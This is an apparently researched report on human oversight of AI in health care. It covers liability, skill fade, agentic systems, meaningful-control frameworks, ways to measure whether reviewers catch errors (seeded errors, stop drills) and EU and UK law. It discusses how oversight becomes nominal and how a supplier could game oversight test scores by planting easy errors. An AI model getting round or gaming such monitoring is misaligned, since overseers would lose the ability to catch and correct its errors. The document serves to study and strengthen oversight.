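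Liability can also move away from the individual. In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. The AMA is protecting its members, and a complete shield would remove one reason to check the AI's work. It would be better to make suppliers liable for hidden faults and employers liable for the tools they choose and the workloads they set. Clinicians would still be liable for carelessness in the checks they had time to make.

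The mock juries provide some evidence about two remedies, disclosing the AI's error rate and having the radiologist double-check the AI's result. Bettelheim says double-checking could also reduce the blame that jurors assign. Both experiments measured jurors' reactions, so they do not show whether doctors would override more often or more accurately. Double-checking also takes time, which adds to the workload problem.

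### Skills that fade

A reviewer who has enough time and no fear of blame may still no longer trust their own judgement. The 2025 colonoscopy study mentioned earlier is the best-known evidence that this could happen. Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The share of examinations in which the doctors found precancerous growths fell by six percentage points.

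The doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience cannot explain the fall. A heavier workload might explain it, since the study only compared one period with another. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the AI was introduced, and tired doctors may miss more.

EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* describes a 2026 article in the medical journal JAMA by the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, the health technology executive Neal Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel. They predict that AI will continue to erode doctors' skills and argue that keeping people in the loop may make care worse. Their argument fits the break-even condition, since a less skilled reviewer corrects fewer errors and wrongly overrides more good decisions.

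But fading skills also make it more dangerous to depend on the AI. Hospitals and health departments still need people who can do the work when the AI fails. Health department staff may have forgotten how to draw up a call list themselves, and new staff may never have learned.

The obvious remedy is regular practice without the system, but this can harm patients if the AI is good. In the Swedish breast screening trial, for example, radiologists found more cancers with AI than without it. If a clinic switched off a similar system for one day a week to keep its radiologists in practice, some women might be diagnosed later.

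Practice on old cases avoids this risk. Radiologists could read past scans whose results are known. Outreach staff could draw up a list from last year's records, then compare it with the system's list and with what happened to the people on each. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) describes a similar proposal for simulation training, checklists for judging AI advice, and records of when that advice helped or misled doctors. These proposals are sensible, but the colonoscopy study did not test whether practice prevents or reverses the loss of skill.

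### Responsibility without control

AI agents, which carry out several steps of a task on their own, could widen the gap between what people answer for and what they can check. For *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (2026), Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues interviewed 25 doctors and nurses in Germany about such systems. One theme they identified was "delegating action without delegating responsibility". The participants hoped for less routine paperwork and better coordination of care, but they also expected new work monitoring the agents, checking the agents' actions and handling exceptions.

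The participants volunteered and were largely describing what they expected, so the interviews do not show how agents will affect their work. To illustrate the concern, suppose an agent arranges follow-up for 60 patients overnight, taking five steps for each. In the morning a nurse receives 60 one-line summaries. She may have to answer for all 300 steps, including those the summaries leave out.

Participants in Mache and colleagues' study thought that meaningful human control would depend on workplace conditions. An employer could, for instance, give the agent no more patients than a nurse has time to check, and have it stop for approval before any step that is hard to reverse. The employer could also state in writing which steps the nurse is responsible for and which remain the organisation's responsibility.

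Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues go further in *Who's really in the loop?*, a viewpoint published in *The Lancet* in June 2026 and summarised by Pakenham-Walsh (2026). They argue that a person in the loop offers more symbolic reassurance than real protection, for three connected reasons:

- AI can amplify existing inequities on a scale that earlier tools could not.
- A single, supposedly neutral reviewer is likely to miss harms that fall on people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once.
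- Clinicians work under constraints, such as a lack of time, that prevent them from seriously questioning the AI's output.

The second reason is that a reviewer's checks can miss a disparity. Suppose a programme chooses from four groups of 100 people. Among speakers of the majority language, it selects 40 men and 60 women. Among speakers of a minority language, it selects 60 men and 40 women. A reviewer who compared men with women would find 100 of each selected, and comparing the two language groups would also give 100 each. Neither check would show that minority-language women were less likely to get a place than majority-language women, so the reviewer would see no reason to use the override.

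The third reason is lack of time, as Cigna's batches of refusals illustrate. This applies especially in many low-income and middle-income countries, where clinicians have very large numbers of patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues warn that a safeguard may even increase the risk there if it assumes someone is always available. A clinic might accept a weaker system because a doctor is supposed to check it, even though the doctor has no time to do so.

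The viewpoint proposes treating AI as one input among several in a clinical discussion, giving communities the authority to suspend harmful systems, and moving liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. It does not test these measures. The child protection meetings in Douglas County, where teams saw a score only after discussing the report, partly tested the first. The teams kept their independence but may also have ignored some good advice.

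Giving the community authority to shut a system down would leave that decision to people who aren't under pressure from a caseload or a manager. They would need access to the system's results for each group, since residents who see only their own cases would struggle to recognise a faulty rule. Making organisations liable is closer to what an employer can do now. A health department could agree in its staff contracts to defend any worker who follows its override procedure, and require its supplier to share the cost when the software is at fault.

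## How can effective oversight be told from nominal oversight?

A health department can give its reviewers time, training and legal protection and still not know whether they catch the AI system's errors. Their oversight may be nominal, meaning it exists in procedure but does not change outcomes when the system is wrong. Researchers have proposed several sets of conditions for telling effective oversight from nominal oversight, and a department can turn most of these conditions into measures.

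### Reasons, knowledge and the power to act

The theory of meaningful human control grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two necessary conditions for such control. The first, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts, so that it would behave differently if these changed. The second, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects.

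A system can give right answers without tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs by detecting snow in the background, so it would have misclassified a husky standing in snow. The American algorithm that used health spending as a measure of sickness had a similar fault.

In the deprived town of the HL-PIVOT scenario, the AI has the residents' medical, legal and shopping records, but these don't show what the residents want. They might care most about the closure of the main employer. If the plan would be the same whatever they cared about, it does not track their reasons. It might still track the philanthropist's reasons, and the theory does not specify whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals. For example,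 an insurer could meet both conditions with software that refused expensive treatments exactly as its executives intended.

The town fails the tracing condition more clearly. The professional knows that residents will hold them responsible for the plan, but cannot understand how the AI produced it. The developers may understand the AI but assume that the professional will judge whether the plan suits the town. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers and military commanders. The gap remains unless one person both understands the AI and recognises their responsibility for its use.

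Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the person who does the overseeing. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person is effective if and only if they meet four conditions:

- **Causal power:** they can change what the system does or what follows from it.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough to recognise a risk and choose a suitable response.
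- **Self-control:** they can decide on an action and carry it out, which exhaustion or extreme boredom may prevent.
- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk, with proper regard for other people's interests.

The professional in the town can refuse the plan, and nothing in the scenario suggests that they are exhausted or indifferent. But they lack epistemic access. Although they know the residents, they can't tell which parts of the plan reflect something they have overlooked and which are mistakes. Sterz and colleagues also argue that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they meet the first three conditions. So if a hidden flaw in the plan later harmed residents, it would be unfair to blame the professional for missing it.

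In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how European Union institutions handle personal data, gives examples of nominal oversight. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, which received different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme compared tax and welfare records and sent debt notices to people who appeared to have been overpaid. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but their targets rewarded volume, and many notices went out without a proper check.

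The advisers whose managers banned overrides lacked causal power. The Australian staff had that power in theory, but management gave them a goal that conflicted with protecting claimants.

A person without real options may also feel less able to understand what is happening. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes a study of people overseeing a drone that crashed. Those with no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the crash than those with a meaningful choice.

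### Beyond the person at the screen

Writing on health care often uses the phrase "meaningful human control" without explaining it. Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023), in *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, reviewed 42 publications that used the phrase and found no robust concept of it for health. Of the 168 passages they analysed, 124 gave no purpose for the control. Only eight of the publications mentioned tracking or tracing.

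Hille and colleagues propose looking at three activities: enabling control, exercising it and evaluating it. In the town, the supplier and the philanthropist could enable control by providing an understandable system and time to study it. The professional exercises control, but nobody evaluates whether that control works. Evaluators are also rarely mentioned in the literature. Government authorities were mentioned most often, and only twice.

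*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, people correct individual outputs. In the systemic layer, they study results in aggregate and redesign or retrain the system. In the compliance layer, they enforce laws and contracts. The professional in the town works only in the real-time layer. No one in the scenario works in the systemic layer, where they could compare the plan's results between neighbourhoods, or in the compliance layer, where they could ask whether the AI was entitled to use legal records.

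The framework also helps to locate a failure. Gaube and colleagues ask whether the right information reaches overseers, whether they notice it and interpret it correctly, whether they are able to act, and whether a suitable action is feasible. A nurse who fails to catch a wrong vaccination date needs a better display if the date was hidden three screens away, but needs training if the nurse saw the date and misread it.

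Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. This is an advantage over the four conditions, which describe the overseer. A well-informed, conscientious person with full authority may seem to meet all four and still make matters worse by overriding a system more accurate than they are. However, Gaube and colleagues have little evidence so far that their framework reduces harm. They tried a template for documenting oversight in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. It exposed problems such as unclear responsibilities, but a programme could fill in the whole template and still miss most errors.

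The EDPS takes the opposite approach and lists 12 false assumptions about oversight. They include the assumptions that a system will hand unusual cases to a person, that people will know what to do, and that oversight can make up for a system's defects. The last would be the most dangerous in the town, because a funder could treat the professional's right to refuse the plan as a reason not to test the AI properly. The list is a good guide to what can go wrong, but a department could not use it to measure how often its own reviewers fail. The EDPS therefore calls for standard measures of performance.

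In all these accounts, a person's presence is not enough, and most of them require both understanding and the ability to act. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary in which three clinical AI researchers take a similar position. They say the overseer needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. They are right to list time separately, but their conditions do not cover motives, which were part of the problem in Australia.

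### Why an override rate proves little

The easiest thing to count is how often reviewers override the system. Suppose two programmes each review 1,000 decisions and report an override rate of 2%.

| | Good system, careful reviewer | Poor system, careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 150 |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 18 | 15 |
| Correct outputs wrongly overridden | 2 | 5 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
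| Mistakes left after review | 4 | 140 |

In the earlier notation, the override rate combines the system's accuracy (a), the share of errors corrected (h) and the share of correct outputs wrongly overridden (f):

override rate = (1 − a)h + af

The rate at which people follow an AI system's recommendations does not by itself show whether their oversight is effective. According to an external audit cited by the EDPS, Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That could mean that VioGén is usually right or that officers seldom question it. The close match between proposed and actual medicine shipments in Sierra Leone is ambiguous in the same way.

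Some errors produce no disagreement between the clinician and the AI. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) cites research on "false confirmation", in which a clinician reaches a wrong conclusion, the AI agrees, and the clinician looks no further. The researchers estimated that this happens in 5% to 30% of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the AI are.

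A change in the override rate is more informative than its level. If a data fault makes a system much worse and the rate stays the same, the reviewers probably have not noticed the problem.

### Planting known errors

A programme can measure h directly by planting errors. X-ray security screening has long used a version of this called Threat Image Projection. Software inserts images of fictional threats at unpredictable moments and then tells operators whether they spotted them.

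*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a procedure for such tests. It is mainly about AI judgement in science, but the steps also suit human reviewers. The tester establishes the right answer independently, keeps a verified copy, introduces one known change, and records how long the check took and what information was available.

In the flu programme described earlier, staff could confirm the vaccination status of 50 residents and then change one detail in a copy of each record, such as by marking an unvaccinated person as vaccinated. Reviewers would know that tests take place but not which records are false. The software would remove the false records after the review so that nobody missed a call.

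Suppose the reviewers catch 30 of the 50 errors, or 60%. Chance affects a result from so few cases, so the programme also needs a range. A standard formula, the Wilson score interval, gives one:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.6, n is 50, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, which gives a range of about 46% to 72%. If 120 of 200 errors were caught, the share would be the same, but the interval would narrow to about 53% to 67%.

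The width of the interval matters because the programme wants to know whether review does more good than harm. Suppose the reviewers also wrongly override six of 200 outputs that staff have confirmed as correct, so f is 3%. If the system is 90% accurate, reviewers need to catch more than 27% of its errors to reduce the total number of mistakes, and they almost certainly do. If the system is 95% accurate, they need to catch more than 57%. The estimate of 60% is above that threshold, but much of the interval is below it, so the test can't show whether review reduces mistakes. The estimate of f is also uncertain, with an interval of about 1% to 6%.

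The choice of errors affects the result as much as their number. If the reviewers caught 24 of 25 obvious errors and six of 25 subtle ones, the total would still be 30. A programme should therefore plant the kinds of mistake that its system makes, along with those that people are likely to make themselves, and report each kind separately. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader improves safety only if the two readers do not fail on the same cases for the same reasons. If a reviewer and a model both rely on an out-of-date address, for example, they will both miss the error.

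Frequent tests can make reviewers unusually alert. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a study of people supervising AI agents whose work sometimes contained defects with no visible sign of trouble. Participants fixed 12 of 24 such defects when the task came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a test with many obvious errors would overstate how well reviewers usually perform. Asking reviewers how well they did is no substitute for testing them, because participants who had missed a defect often remained highly confident.

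A seeded error in a single record also tests only the person who checks records. To test a programme manager, someone could remove most of one district from a practice copy of the call list and see whether the manager notices. Testing for omissions is especially important in public health because reviewers often see only the selected names.

### Measuring the other conditions

Seeded errors mainly test epistemic access. Other conditions need other measures.

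| Condition | What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Whether overrides take effect, and how long a shutdown takes | Messages continue after the order to stop |
| Self-control | Time per case, and errors caught at different points in a shift | Reviewers catch far fewer errors late in the day |
| Fitting intentions | Errors caught when a correction helps or hurts a target | Reviewers miss more errors when a correction would cost their employer money |
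| Tracking | The output before and after a change in stated priorities | The plan stays the same |
| Tracing | Whether a named person can describe the system's weaknesses and accepts responsibility for its use | The knowledge and the responsibility belong to different people |

**Time per case** can expose reviews that are too fast to be genuine, such as the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on each refusal. In the study of AI agents, participants who found a defect also tended to spend longer on the task. But a longer average is not always better. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), specialists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with approaches such as looking for the AI's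 typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline marks. A skilled reviewer may therefore spend almost no time on most cases and ten minutes on a few. A programme should look at the full range of times, not just the average, and at whether reviewers opened the evidence before they approved a decision.

**Outcomes after overrides** show whether a correction worked. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) describes a scoring method for clinical AI in which an assessor who doesn't know which arm of the experiment a case comes from records whether the original error persists and whether a new problem has appeared. An override can create a new problem when, for instance, adding one woman to a full call list means removing another. A programme also needs to follow up a random sample of decisions that reviewers accepted, because studying only overrides would not reveal the errors reviewers missed.

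**Results by population group** can reveal failures that an average hides. Suppose half of the 50 seeded errors concern speakers of the majority language and half concern speakers of a minority language. If reviewers catch 22 of the first 25 but only eight of the second, the overall catch rate is still 60%, but the rates for the two groups are 88% and 32%. Even with so few cases, the 95% confidence intervals (about 70% to 96% and 17% to 52%) do not overlap.

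Reviewers do not always correct unfairness, even when they can. The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from an AI that was not. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

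**Stop drills** test whether staff can shut a system down in practice. Sterz and colleagues call an option that makes no real difference, such as a broken stop button, a "pseudo-option". In a drill, the duty doctor orders a shutdown without warning and staff record when the last message leaves. If the system sends 100 messages a minute and the supplier takes 45 minutes to respond, 4,500 people will receive a message after the order. The drill should use test messages and continue until staff are working from the fallback list. At least one drill should take place at a weekend, when the person who knows the password may be away.

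### Better than what?

These measures show how reviewers behave, but a programme also needs a standard for success. Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound study used two: people working with the AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people alone.

To apply them, a programme needs to measure the accuracy of the system alone, of staff without the system, and of staff with it, all on the same set of past cases with known answers. The figures below are invented.

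| | System alone | Staff alone | Staff with the system | Better than the system alone? | No worse than staff alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 90% | 80% | 87% | No | Yes |
| After a data fault | 60% | 80% | 75% | Yes | No |

In each row, the same reviewers pass one standard and fail the other. The right standard depends on the alternative. A department deciding whether to let its system act without review should compare the reviewed system with the system alone. A department deciding whether to replace an older process run by people should ask whether the new arrangement is at least as good as the old one.

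Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of ambition that can guide a department's choice of goal for oversight. The least demanding is handover, where people take over when the system fails. Next is error detection, and the most demanding is synergy, where people and AI together outperform either alone. A department that wants only a reliable handover could accept a small loss of accuracy on normal days in exchange. It should then test its staff mainly on breakdowns, because their performance on normal days is little evidence of how well they can take over.

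### Can a requirement for oversight do harm?

Ben Green argued in a 2022 paper that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms can make matters worse. According to Sterz and colleagues, he examined 41 policy documents from around the world. He starts from the policies' assumption that people can oversee algorithms. Research gives little support for it, since people often accept wrong outputs and override correct ones. A policy that relies on this assumption can therefore make a faulty algorithm look safe and let the agency that chose it escape responsibility for the harm. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, quote his conclusion that such policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government".

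Green wants to reverse the burden of proof, so that an institution would need evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so. In the town, the supplier would have to show before launch that professionals can tell a good plan from a bad one. Without that evidence, the professionals' right to refuse a plan would not count as a safeguard.

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes how a hospital's oversight is supposed to reduce the risks of an AI tool and so build trust among patients, managers and the public. If reviewers catch few errors, the risk remains but trust may grow anyway. Patients would then be less cautious than if nobody had promised them a human check.

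Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed and that people have caught errors in some real systems, as the child protection workers in Allegheny County did. Better design can also help. In one approach, the system produces a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the system acts on it. If it has several, a person chooses. For certain tasks, people made more accurate decisions when they had to choose from such a set.

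This reply weakens Green's account of the evidence more than it weakens his proposal. The proposal is still justified if people only sometimes fail badly as overseers, as long as nobody can tell in advance which programmes will be affected. In that case, a department has to test its own reviewers.

The legal scholar Johann Laux offers a different answer, which he calls institutionalised distrust. Democracies use limited terms, shared decisions and courts to contain the damage from incompetent or dishonest officials, and Laux would apply the same thinking to human overseers. His six principles, as the EDPS summarises them, include a written justification for using the system, rotation of supervisory roles, decisions by more than one person, and publication of test results on how well oversight works. These would make it harder for one careless reviewer to do lasting damage. They may work less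 well if the whole organisation shares a bias, and the EDPS cites the recruitment and lending experiment as a reason for doubt.

It is also hard to prove before deployment that oversight will work. A breakdown that happens once in five years will probably not occur during a three-month trial, and seeded errors can only imitate failures that somebody has thought of. Gaube and colleagues warn that standard evaluation methods may be too simple for the task. *READY or Not* (2026) presents a way to test a business AI agent together with its human reviewers, under a stated oversight policy, and to report reliability, reviewer workload and cost, but nobody has shown that this would work for a call list or a vaccine campaign.

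A sensible version of Green's rule would require more proof where mistakes do more harm. A service that sends appointment reminders might need one round of seeded errors and a stop drill, while a system that orders people into quarantine should need a full comparison with and without human review. Both should be retested after launch, because their data change, experienced staff leave and vigilance can fade. As with ethical review, the rule should also account for what people lose while they wait.

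Wilson and colleagues take up Green's argument and call the problem "humanwashing". Like greenwashing, it is the use of flattering language to hide an awkward fact, in this case that a person "in the loop" may have no effect on decisions. They also object to the word "loop". A remotely controlled robot has a real loop, because information flows from sensors to a person and instructions flow back. In most decision systems, the result does not routinely return to the places the information came from. A doctor who approves an insurance refusal, for instance, may never learn what happened to the patient.

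They want readers to ask of any such claim what effect the person has on decisions and whether there is evidence for it. These questions are more important than their criticism of the metaphor. They consider a claim likely to be humanwashing if the person has no evident effect. That test is a little harsh, because there may be an effect that nobody has measured. A small charity that has never tested its reviewers may not be trying to deceive anyone, but it has no basis for telling the public that its reviewers keep them safe.

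A buyer can ask a supplier for figures instead of accepting its claim to have human oversight. The supplier might report that in the last quarter reviewers caught 30 of 50 deliberately planted errors, wrongly changed six of 200 correct outputs and stopped the system within 12 minutes in an unannounced drill. The supplier could improve its score by planting easy errors, so the buyer or someone else with no stake in the result should choose the errors.

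## What does the law require?

Some of the main rules on automated decisions in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States require that a person be able to override a system, and some let people challenge a decision. None requires a health department to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. Most protect individuals who face a serious decision, such as a refusal of care, so they often don't cover the smaller decisions that public health systems make about large numbers of people.

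### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Article 14 applies to providers, the organisations that develop a system, and Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use it.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

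- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the regulator.

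These duties cover much of what Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight, especially the power to intervene and the knowledge to do it well. They do less to address overseers' motives and working conditions. "Support" could include enough time for each case and protection from blame, but Article 26 does not define the term.

The duty concerning automation bias has a similar weakness. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias, and that the duty will be hard to enforce. A provider can put a warning in the manual but cannot reduce a reviewer's caseload. Awareness also does not guarantee better decisions, since flawed advice still misled the doctors with AI training in the Pakistani trial.

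### When the duties apply

Neither article applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

| Duty | Date |
|---|---|
| Support AI literacy among staff | Since February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| Tell people when they are dealing with an AI system | Since 2 August 2026 |
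| Articles 14 and 26, for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act | From 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |

The law leaves a large gap for older systems. If a private clinic starts using an Annex III system in November 2027 and nobody significantly changes its design, the high-risk duties may never apply to it. A public health authority with the same system would have until August 2030 to comply.

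Medical devices could also face lighter requirements under the Act. The Commission can limit some requirements where product law already gives equal protection, and it must specify these cases by August 2027. It can limit Article 14 but not Article 26, so a hospital would still have to appoint competent overseers even if the device maker's design duties came from another law.

The Omnibus also weakened the duty to train staff. Organisations must now "take measures to support" AI literacy, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Another change could make bias easier to find, because since July 2026 providers and deployers may, under strict conditions, use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct certain biases. This permits the kind of check that exposed bias in the American cost algorithm, but does not require deployers to do one.

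### Which public health systems are high-risk?

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. For public health, the most important uses in Annex III are deciding, on behalf of a public authority, who is eligible for essential services such as health care, and sorting emergency calls or patients by urgency.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) gives examples of each. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) explains that the guidelines are not binding, but that regulators are expected to use them as a benchmark. Applied to the kinds of system described earlier, the guidelines suggest the following.

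| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations to breast screening that include an eligibility check | Yes | The system evaluates who can have a health service |
| Sharing out a limited number of home-care hours | Yes | Priority affects access to essential care |
| Triage in an emergency department | Yes | Annex III lists it |
| Software that estimates a patient's risk of heart disease | Usually | It is normally a medical device that an outside body must assess |
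| A list of people who may need preventive care | No, with a condition | The list must not influence who gets the service |
| A ranking for a limited number of outreach calls | Unclear | It depends on whether the call affects access to a service |
| A chatbot that gives general health information | No | It must only disclose that it is an AI system |

The outreach ranking is the hardest case to classify. The draft guidelines exclude a system from the high-risk category if it only identifies people in need of preventive care, as long as nobody uses its results to rank people, leave them out or affect their access to the service in any other way. The invented flu programme chooses 2,000 people a week for a call. If anyone over 65 can walk into a clinic and get the vaccine, the city could argue that the list affects only who receives a reminder. If callers book people into scarce appointments,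 the list affects access and is probably high-risk. A ranking for 100 home visits would probably be high-risk too, because the visit is the service.

The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task, such as summarising medical reports for an official who must still check the relevant information before deciding. But the exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and ranking people by their health or behaviour is a form of profiling.

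Under the draft guidelines, a department cannot avoid the high-risk category by adding a human reviewer, because human involvement does not change what the system is for, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, says that one module with an Annex III use makes the whole combined system high-risk. A health promotion chatbot could therefore become high-risk after a single update if it started checking whether residents qualified for a public service.

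Experts disagree about how the EU AI Act classifies some health chatbots. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, place both general health chatbots and symptom checkers on hospital websites in a lighter category, for which the main duty is disclosure. Colbert, Druga and colleagues, in *Trustworthy AI in Health*, conclude that a British chatbot that collects information for referrals to talking therapy would probably be high-risk under the Act. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page lists a chatbot that triages people in a mental health crisis as high-risk. The label "chatbot" therefore does little to determine a system's category. A symptom checker may also count as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis.

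FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, reminded its members that the disclosure duty already applies. Users of a vaccination chatbot must be told that they are talking to a machine, but the duty gives them no right to have a person check the answer.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to tell people when a system helps to make decisions about them, but only for the uses listed in Annex III. An AI system that reads mammograms is normally classed as high-risk because it is a medical device, rather than under Annex III, so this duty would not cover it. Colbert and colleagues found that women in Germany's screening programme were not told that AI had helped to examine their scans.

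### SCHUFA and scores that people follow

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies across the EU, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. If the decision uses health data, the organisation needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

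An organisation could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told OQ her score but would not reveal how it had weighted the data, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

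The German court that referred the case saw a gap in this argument. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The CJEU ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the dispute was over whether a score could count as a decision, and nobody disputed that refusing credit was serious enough or that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically.

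The same reasoning could apply in health. Suppose a company gives older people a frailty score, and a council refuses home care to almost everyone who scores below 40. Even if council staff sign each refusal, the score could still count as the decision under Article 22. Because the score uses health data, the company would need explicit consent or a suitable law to produce scores for this purpose.

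The SCHUFA judgment does not set a percentage above which reliance counts as strong. A high rate of agreement, like an override rate, would not show whether staff had checked the score. The judgment also applies only to people who face a serious effect. A refusal of home care would probably qualify and a quarantine order certainly would, but a missed reminder to get a flu vaccine probably would not.

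People's rights under Article 22 also depend on which exception an organisation uses. If it relies on a contract or consent, people can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A public body will more often rely on a law, which must contain "suitable measures" to protect people. The introduction to the GDPR says that these should include human intervention, but the binding text leaves the details to that law.

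These rules may change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that separate proposals to amend the GDPR were still under negotiation when the AI Act amendments took effect in July 2026. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, member states had dropped a plan to weaken Article 22 in a draft compromise.

### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR on 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. Like the EU's Article 22, Article 22A covers only decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect.

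The new law loosens the rules for ordinary personal data, but Article 22B keeps tight restrictions on health data. To automate a significant decision based on health data, a health body needs the person's explicit consent for all the data used. Without that consent, the decision must be necessary for a contract or be required or authorised by law, and there must also be a substantial public interest. Most systems that decide who gets care would face this stricter test.

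Article 22C entitles people to information about a significant automated decision, a chance to make their case, human intervention and a way to contest the result. Article 22D lets the government specify by regulation when human involvement counts as meaningful. Without such a rule, the law sets no minimum time for a review and no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch.

The rights in Article 22C do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision, so organisations have a legal incentive to claim that their reviewers play a real part. The person affected usually cannot see whether the reviewer opened the file. Article 22 of the EU's GDPR creates the same incentive. The SCHUFA judgment limits it, but British courts do not have to follow that judgment because it came after Brexit.

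### The Tameside duty

A much older rule of British public law may apply to officials who approve an AI recommendation. In 1976 the education secretary tried to make Tameside council carry out a school reorganisation that its newly elected leaders had abandoned. The courts ruled against him. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, said that a minister must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed to answer it. Lawyers call this the Tameside duty.

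An official who is responsible by law for a decision must make reasonable inquiries first. This duty arguably applies when the official uses AI, because an AI recommendation is only one piece of information and may be incomplete or wrong. An official who approves a recommendation without asking how reliable it is for similar cases, or what data it left out, may not have made reasonable inquiries, and a court could cancel the decision.

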